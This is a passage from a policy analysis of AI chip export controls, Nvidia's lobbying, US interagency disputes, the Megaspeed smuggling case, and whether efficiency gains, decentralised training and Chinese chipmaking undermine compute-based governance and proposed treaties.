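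Nvidia next successfully opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for advanced chips. Eastland reported that Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop it. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Huang said that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks reminded him that he had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States a year earlier. Huang said he did not remember the comment or know the details of the bill.

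### Companies on the other side

The GAIN AI Act divided the industry because it would have benefited Nvidia's American customers by putting them ahead of Chinese buyers for scarce chips. Microsoft and Anthropic supported it, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it did too. All three need large numbers of these chips, so the rule would have helped them regardless of its effect on security.

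Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about the Diffusion Rule. In early 2025, Microsoft asked the Trump administration to drop the national caps but keep the security standards for data centres. This suited Microsoft, which wanted to build in many countries in the rule's middle group and could meet the standards. OpenAI wanted to keep the three groups of countries but admit more to the top one. Anthropic supported the rule and asked for a lower limit on what small buyers could import without a licence. Anthropic has long presented its support for export controls as a matter of national security, but it also competes with Chinese developers that would have fewer chips.

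Oracle has different interests because it rents to those developers. According to Tom's Hardware, Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in South-East Asian data centres. Oracle's American headquarters would exempt it from the licences for Malaysia or Indonesia, but not from the threshold for Chinese customers. According to a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks's office in July 2026, all three chip bills in the defence package faced significant opposition in the technology industry, although companies lobbied differently on each.

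### Nvidia's own limits on Chinese customers

While opposing government controls, Nvidia began imposing its own. The *Financial Times* reported on 3 November 2026 that Nvidia had told cloud companies worldwide to do at least 51 per cent of their business with non-Chinese customers. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* says Nvidia introduced the requirement during the summer for new contracts and its sales staff communicated it verbally. Nvidia also cut the number of Asian companies authorised to buy its AI chips by more than half in 2026.

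Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the cap. It said American policy encourages every cloud company "to win business everywhere they can", according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. This is hard to reconcile with telling those companies to limit their Chinese business. Perhaps Nvidia wanted to reassure Congress without publicly admitting that it was turning away customers.

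The cap would not keep an operator within the November rule. In a data centre with 36,000 B200s, 49 per cent of the capacity is about 635 million TPP, more than 50 times the threshold. But the cap would keep any one Chinese customer below half of the capacity, the level at which BIS says the chips were always "for" that customer. Smaller cloud companies may find the cap harder to meet than the large American ones. One provider in Singapore said it was difficult to find enough customers who were neither Chinese nor in the United States.

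In late November Nvidia went further and stopped shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with the new licences. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026) reports that Nvidia told Dell and Supermicro not to deliver orders there, and that it was unclear how long the pause would last. BIS had intended to review applications case by case, but for a time a Thai company could not get these servers even if it had no Chinese customers. The company could send BIS comments on the rule until January but had no comparable way to challenge Nvidia's decision.

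### Commerce, Treasury and Congress

American officials also disagree. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted lighter restrictions than Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer did, according to the Los Angeles Times. Bessent spent months pushing for action against Chinese companies that used American chips through third countries. Advisers who opposed commercial conflict with China slowed this effort, as did Trump's wish to keep good relations with Xi.

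A scandal at Nvidia brought the dispute into the open. In mid-November Huang resigned over his relationship with Alice Huang, who worked for Megaspeed, but Nvidia reappointed him on 23 November. American intelligence officials believe she may be a Chinese spy, which China denies. On 13 November Bessent told CNBC that several departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export blacklist. "Commerce has the pen," he said, in an unusual public criticism of a cabinet colleague (Boston 25 News, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). BIS had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024. A person familiar with the investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened.

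Three days later BIS announced the November rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed. The same day, Trump told reporters that one view in the disagreement was that "you don't want to insult China" and the other was to "do what you have to do". He declined to call either view wrong.

Bessent's victory did not satisfy Congress. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and similar chips to Chinese companies, and that BIS had approved about a quarter of them. The next day Bessent said that these older chips needed no further restrictions (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). BIS replied to the committee that applicants had to meet additional security requirements, and Nvidia said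 that its shipments had been limited and legal.

Two senior Democrats told Lutnick to preserve his records on Nvidia's exports, and Republican committee chairmen asked to question Kessler. Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

These divisions make American promises less valuable to other governments. Singapore can negotiate "trusted access" with Kessler, but Congress or the Treasury may later want different terms. The divisions also give foreign governments and companies more people to lobby, as Nvidia has shown.

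### Which objections a shared authority would remove

The complaints about information would be the easiest for a shared authority to address. If Singapore and Malaysia belonged to a common register, they could see which companies had bought chips for use on their territory without asking Washington. Members would still withhold some intelligence, but basic sales records are much less sensitive.

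A shared authority could also stop treating companies differently according to where they are headquartered, so Singtel and Digital Realty would follow the same rules in the same building. Inequality between states would be harder to remove. The 2025 draft treaty gives the first seats on its council to the United States and China, and Forethought's joint project gives the United States 52 per cent of the equity. Malaysia would have little influence in either, so it might end up following rules set by two great powers instead of by Washington alone.

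A treaty would answer China's complaint about long-arm jurisdiction, because states that join agree to its rules. But inspectors in a Chinese data centre would intrude on China's affairs much more than an export licence does. China objects to American control over Chinese companies' contracts in Malaysia, so there is little reason to expect it to welcome American inspectors in Shanghai. Singapore's offer to help with checks suggests that small states that depend on foreign chips would find inspection easier to accept.

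If every major supplier observed the same limits, Nvidia would no longer lose customers to Huawei because of them, which would remove Huang's best argument. But a treaty that capped chip production or large training runs would still reduce Nvidia's sales, possibly by more than current controls do, and would restrict American data centres that now need no licence. Microsoft and Anthropic, which supported putting American buyers first, might well oppose such limits on themselves.

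Confidentiality would probably become a bigger problem under a shared authority, because more governments would want to see the records. A cloud company that reluctantly tells the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who its customers are would have more reason to refuse if Chinese officials could also see that information. Restricting access would help, but the authority would have to persuade companies that no member government could use the authority's inspectors or records to spy.

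Governments would still have some distrust of a shared authority, but for different reasons. No single president could double a country's allowance, take a share of chip sales or reverse the rules after a summit. Each member would instead have to worry about how the others voted and whether they were cheating. This might be better for Malaysia than waiting for decisions from Washington, but the United States, which now makes most of the decisions, would give up control.

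## Whether control of chips gives control of AI

Even an authority that every government trusted could fail, because control of chips may not give control of AI. The argument for centralisation rests on four premises:

1. The most capable AI needs very many advanced chips.
2. Few companies can make those chips.
3. The chips stay where the records say they are.
4. Whoever controls the chips uses that power for the stated purpose.

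If control of chips does not give control of AI, how much that matters depends on the policy's aim. The United States uses export licences to keep China behind in AI, which can work as long as China has fewer chips than it wants. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would keep everyone below a fixed level of AI capability, so a single well-equipped party that exceeded that level could defeat it.

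### Gains in training efficiency

Developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computation, through better algorithms and better data. Researchers agree that this is happening quickly but differ widely on the rate. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates an efficiency gain of about 1.6 times a year if the amount of data and the size of the model stay the same. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly 3 to 4 times a year, one of them from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published an estimate of about 60 times a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

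These researchers are partly measuring different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out the benefit of better data. The estimate of 60 times concerns how much less computation later developers need to match an existing ability, and they may have help that the first developer lacked, such as an older model's answers to train on. This catch-up rate matters more to a regulator because it determines how soon developers can reach a dangerous ability with little computation. But the data are poor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same level with less computation and finds yearly gains of anywhere from 2 to 400 times.

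Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year. Suppose that governments had fixed a limit of 10^24 FLOP, as in their draft. If a model took C FLOP to train when it came out, the number of years until someone could match it within the limit is

t = ln(C ÷ 10^24) ÷ ln 3

For GPT-4, C is about 2.1 × 10^25, so t is 3.04 ÷ 1.10, or about 2.8 years.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | When a run within the limit would match it |
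|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | End of 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Early 2026 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Early 2031 |

In 2023 the limit would have kept developers far below GPT-4, but on this assumption it would now permit a model just as good. When developers could match Grok 4 within the limit depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If it improved by a factor of only 1.6 a year, they could not do so until about 2038. At a factor of 10 the date would be early 2028, and at a factor of 60 it would be the start of 2027.

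Officials could keep the limit equally strict by cutting it to a third every year. After a little over four years it would be 10^22 FLOP, the size below which the draft lets developers train without telling anyone. The draft bans efficiency research to avoid such cuts. Scher and colleagues are particularly worried about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold by itself, which is equivalent to nearly two years of progress at once.

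Defenders of compute controls can reply that many of these gains appear only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network. At 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements tested gave a combined gain of about 8 times. When the results are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers alone gives a gain of 352 times. If this is right, someone with a few gaming cards cannot exploit most of the progress. But a run of 10^24 FLOP is easily large enough to benefit, so the reply does little to defend the draft's limit. Ho also points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figures for larger runs rely on a very long extrapolation.

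Finding new methods takes chips too. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team concluded that the biggest algorithmic advances had taken large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A shortage of chips may therefore slow down discovery, although it cannot stop anyone from copying a published method.

Efficiency gains also help whoever has the most chips. If a new method makes an American company's 100,000 chips and a Chinese company's 10,000 chips three times as productive, the ratio between them is still ten to one. Export controls can therefore preserve a lead without keeping any particular ability out of China for long.

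### Training spread over many sites

In distributed training, one developer links several large data centres, whereas in decentralised training many contributors pool small clusters or home computers over the internet. Policy debates often confuse the two, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025).

Distributed training is a modest problem for a chip authority. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt training run could be split across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Each site would draw more than 800 megawatts on average, so satellites could easily find the sites. The authority would only have to count linked sites together, as BIS does in its November rule.

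Decentralised training could be a more serious problem, because the individual clusters may be too small to appear on any register. The main obstacle is slow connections. With standard methods and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Newer methods send less data, because each site trains alone for up to 500 steps and compresses what it then shares. However, a run across 10,000 sites might need six times as many FLOP as a run in one place.

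The largest decentralised training runs have used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, around a thousandth of what Grok 4 used. Their compute has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. If both trends continued, decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough chips this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, which simulated proteins, could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much hardware as Bitcoin's, worth some $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

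For a treaty, the leading models are the wrong comparison. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Templar, performed about 9 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second in December 2025. It would therefore reach the draft treaty's limit in

10^24 ÷ (9 × 10^17) ≈ 1.1 million seconds, or 13 days

The draft forbids such networks, and governments could probably shut down the existing ones because they recruit contributors in public. A secret network would be much harder to find, but it would also have more trouble recruiting volunteers.

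Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, that governments could respond by tightening the draft's limits on the size and memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or giving the task to intelligence agencies. Each would mean more surveillance of people who are doing nothing wrong.

Mueller is the most sceptical, arguing that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes the argument seriously and warns that leading training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Nobody has trained one of the very largest models on scattered small machines, so for those models the evidence so far is against Mueller. But Mueller may already be close to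 right for a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP. Kryś and colleagues add that export controls stay relevant either way, presumably because a decentralised network still needs a supply of chips.

### Running a model after training

Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest published models take up around a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold such a model, and 16 leave some working space. An owner could therefore run it within the draft treaty's 16-chip ceiling.

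Scher and colleagues accept this for existing models, which they do not consider catastrophically dangerous. But if a developer trained a dangerous model and its weights leaked, monitoring large data centres would no longer contain it. Barnett says that even if the weights had not leaked, there is no known way to prove to another government that every copy is gone.

Model development is also moving away from the single large training run that a FLOP limit is designed for. Final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research computing, according to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In one common method, a model writes many answers to a problem and then learns from the best ones. When Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, the machines that wrote the answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. Writing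 answers needs little communication between sites, so limits on the links between chips would not hinder it much.

Few good public figures exist for the share of AI compute used to run models, but running them is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

The defenders' best answer is that sixteen chips can run one copy of a large model for a limited number of users, but serving millions of people or running thousands of automated researchers takes large data centres. Barnett thinks that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs for a very long time or in very many copies, it may be possible to run it that way only in clusters that inspectors already monitor. Control of chips would then still limit how much people can do with a model, even after it had stopped limiting who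 has one.

### Chinese chip production

Outside China, a few companies still dominate the chip supply. Estimates of what China can add are rough, partly because Huawei's chips differ so much from Nvidia's. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei shipped about 136,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 per cent of shipments by the five largest designers. At that pace, it would ship about 540,000 in a year.

Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR processors in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. If each has half the H100's speed with 8-bit numbers, which is roughly what Huawei has announced, they would equal about 380,000 H100s. An earlier plan was for up to 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) in 2026, including some already in stock, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive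 AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*. Even if every die were as fast as a whole H100, which is a generous assumption, the total would be about a third of what the five largest designers shipped in one quarter. None of these figures includes Cambricon, another large Chinese supplier.

Production is the main constraint. SMIC makes the 950PR without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC. SMIC wants to increase its most advanced production fivefold over two years. If Huawei's output grew by the same factor from its late-2025 pace, it would reach about 2.7 million H100-equivalents a year. That is about 15 per cent of what the five designers were shipping in late 2025, and they are expanding too.

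Huawei has also used TSMC's factories, allegedly obtaining more than 2 million chips through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. If these were the dies that Huawei combines in pairs to make its Ascend 910C, they would be enough for about a million processors, more than Huawei planned to make in 2026. But at no more than one H100-equivalent each, these processors would equal at most 5 per cent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

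If the allegation is true, the concentrated supply chain didn't help, because the manufacturer at its centre did not know whom it was supplying. BIS has applied stricter rules to foreign chip factories since January 2025, which should make a repeat harder.

Chinese suppliers are doing better in their home market than one would expect from these numbers. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects the two companies to dominate it, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a similar forecast from analysts. This is partly because Beijing restricts American chips. Suppliers can also hold 90 per cent of a market that is short of chips without making many.

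DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, which suit running models better than training them. Chinese companies may therefore become independent of foreign chips first for running models, which takes up a growing share of their computing.

American influence over other countries should last longer. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company has no plans for large exports because demand at home exceeds what it can supply, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, so Malaysia and Brazil cannot yet replace Nvidia with Huawei. The concentration of chipmaking would also help a treaty that included China, because Huawei depends on SMIC and inspectors would have only a few more factories to watch.

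### Smuggling estimates and prosecutions

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. CSIS cites analysts who think that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. That figure is hard to interpret, because Nvidia designed those chips to be legal to sell there, and MEXC News reports that Nvidia sold about a million of one of them, the H20, in 2024 alone.

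Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China, which is only 0.5 to 5 per cent of the world's stock. But 100,000 H100s in one cluster, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. The smuggled chips are presumably spread among many buyers, though, and a cluster that size would be difficult to hide.

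In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server manufacturer Supermicro and two other people. They allegedly sent about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing H200 and B200 chips to China through a South-East Asian front company, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. At $40,000 a chip, that sum would buy at most about 62,500 chips. If the allegation is accurate, one group could have moved almost half as many chips as the 140,000 estimated for all smuggling to China in 2024. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself.

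UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore cloud company Megaspeed* reports US agencies as saying that under Trump they have charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor cases and that fines for export violations have risen 18-fold. More cases could result from better enforcement or from more smuggling, so these figures do not show whether smuggling is rising or falling.

Prices are better evidence that enforcement has some effect. One Chinese buyer reportedly paid more than four times the usual price for a rack of B300s, and such buyers probably also have trouble with repairs and support. CSIS concludes that the controls can delay Chinese developers but not decisively block them. It cites DeepSeek, which built competitive models with a mixture of chips bought before the ban, sanctioned imports and smuggled hardware.

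Defenders can also argue that governments have hardly tried to track chips. CSIS estimates that a worldwide network of servers for location checks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, far less than the $2.5 billion worth of servers allegedly diverted. CSIS is more worried that BIS lacks the staff and tools to follow up on what such a network might detect.

### The Megaspeed case

The US Commerce Department began investigating the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department reported in The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025*. Singapore's own investigation concerns possible false declarations about server purchases.

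In March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said that servers in a fraud case had gone to Malaysia, but that Singapore could not tell whether they had then gone to another country. Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, and three men had just been charged. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," said Shanmugam, who asked the United States and Malaysia for information (CNA, *Probe on Nvidia exports*). The investigation had started with an anonymous tip rather than a shipping record or an export licence.

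In June 2025 American agents and Singaporean officials jointly inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. The Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation, which is still open. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

On 12 November Singapore's home affairs ministry said that, despite repeated requests, it had received "limited information or assistance" from the American authorities about Supermicro, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Supermicro says it has worked openly with the authorities and that Megaspeed was never its customer, RedState's *Singapore’s Nvidia Revelations Raise New Questions About Commerce’s Paused Chip Probe* (2026) reports.

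Singapore and the United States are working on a way to share information so that the United States can enforce its own controls, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The company says its business is legitimate and lawful. Singapore's police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the declarations, but warned her for playing down her role in the company. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in mid-November there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of his country, though his government was still checking customs records.

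If chips did disappear, the governments involved would have struggled to notice. The servers' American suppliers had sales records, Singapore had customs declarations, and Malaysia had the data centres. A shared register would have combined these records, and an inspector could then have checked them against the machines. The case is therefore at least as good an argument for a register as against one. It is stronger evidence against licensing by one state, because the United States wanted Singapore's help but was slow to help Singapore in return.

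The uncertainty has also hurt companies that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. Bankers told The Straits Times that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled by mid-November.

### When the controller changes its aims

American policy on the H20 and H200 reversed several times, but the licensing system kept working. The government could block the H20 and then allow it again because it controlled the chip's export. It used that control for different purposes at different times.

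The export controls were originally meant to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. A *New York Times* investigation published in November 2026 found that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them. Lau and colleagues report that some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's armed forces. The newspaper also reported that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

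Governments may also change the rules to gain something in trade negotiations. When H20 sales resumed in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. American officials now say that export controls are not up for negotiation with China. But once a government has traded away one restriction, its partners have reason to wonder whether the next is also meant for bargaining, even if the exchange may have been a good one, as a defender could argue, because rare earths matter to American security too. Thailand's trade deal came the day after BIS tightened controls on the country. There is no public evidence that chips were part of the deal, but a Thai official might well have had them in mind.

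The controller can also gain power over the companies it regulates. President Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang in November. Lau and colleagues do not report that either man threatened to withhold licences. They would hardly have needed to, because the directors know that the government decides where Nvidia may sell. House Democrats are separately investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but nobody has established that they did.

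Congress provides some protection. It has released licensing records, called witnesses and drafted laws that would narrow the government's discretion. But it acts slowly, since the records released in November 2026 described approvals made by May.

An international authority could make it harder for one government to reverse policy, but it could also concentrate more power. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse a system that centralises data centres, monitors training and tracks researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They would reduce the risk of abuse through narrow powers, transparency and control by several states. Their reply is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting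 surveillance now for protection from a distant risk.

Even milder measures can concentrate power. Barnett recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and having them rent from large cloud companies instead, so that governments could find the chips more easily. This would give more business to the five American companies that already own most of the world's AI compute. Kryś and colleagues list a less concentrated industry as a possible benefit of decentralised training, which the draft treaty would largely forbid.

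### Effects on registers, licences and treaties

Depending on the kind of control, some of these failures would defeat it, while others would only delay its effects or make it more expensive.

| What goes wrong | Registers | Export licences | Treaties with training limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training becomes more efficient | Costs rise as smaller clusters begin to matter | Still delay rivals, but for less time | Defeated eventually, unless the limit falls or research slows |
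| Training spreads over many small sites | Costs rise | Little effect so far | Costs rise now; could defeat a low limit |
| China makes more of its own chips | Incomplete unless China reports | Less delay for China; little effect elsewhere yet | Little effect if China joins; defeated if it does not |
| Smugglers move chips | Entries become wrong and inspections cost more | Rivals pay more and wait longer | A large hidden stock could defeat the limit |
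| The controller changes its aims | Records stay accurate, but members may use them to spy | The purpose can fail overnight | Vetoes slow changes, but a great power can leave |

Technical failures damage treaties most, because a treaty has to stop the most determined violator, while a licence only has to hinder the average one. Licences are the most vulnerable to political failure, since one government can reverse them on its own. Registers are the most robust, mainly because they are expected to do the least.

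Some failures are also much harder to undo than others. Barnett classes algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and the loss of track of existing chips as difficult to reverse. A state's refusal to accept inspections is reversible, because a new government can accept them. By the same reasoning, a president can restore a licence requirement in a day, but inspectors might need years to find chips that nobody recorded. This is a good argument for starting a register early, even if a government has not decided how it would use it.

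The failures also make one another worse. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would have needed 40 years to train a model like Grok 4 with 2025 methods. If training efficiency triples each year, the same cluster could do it in about two months with 2030 methods.
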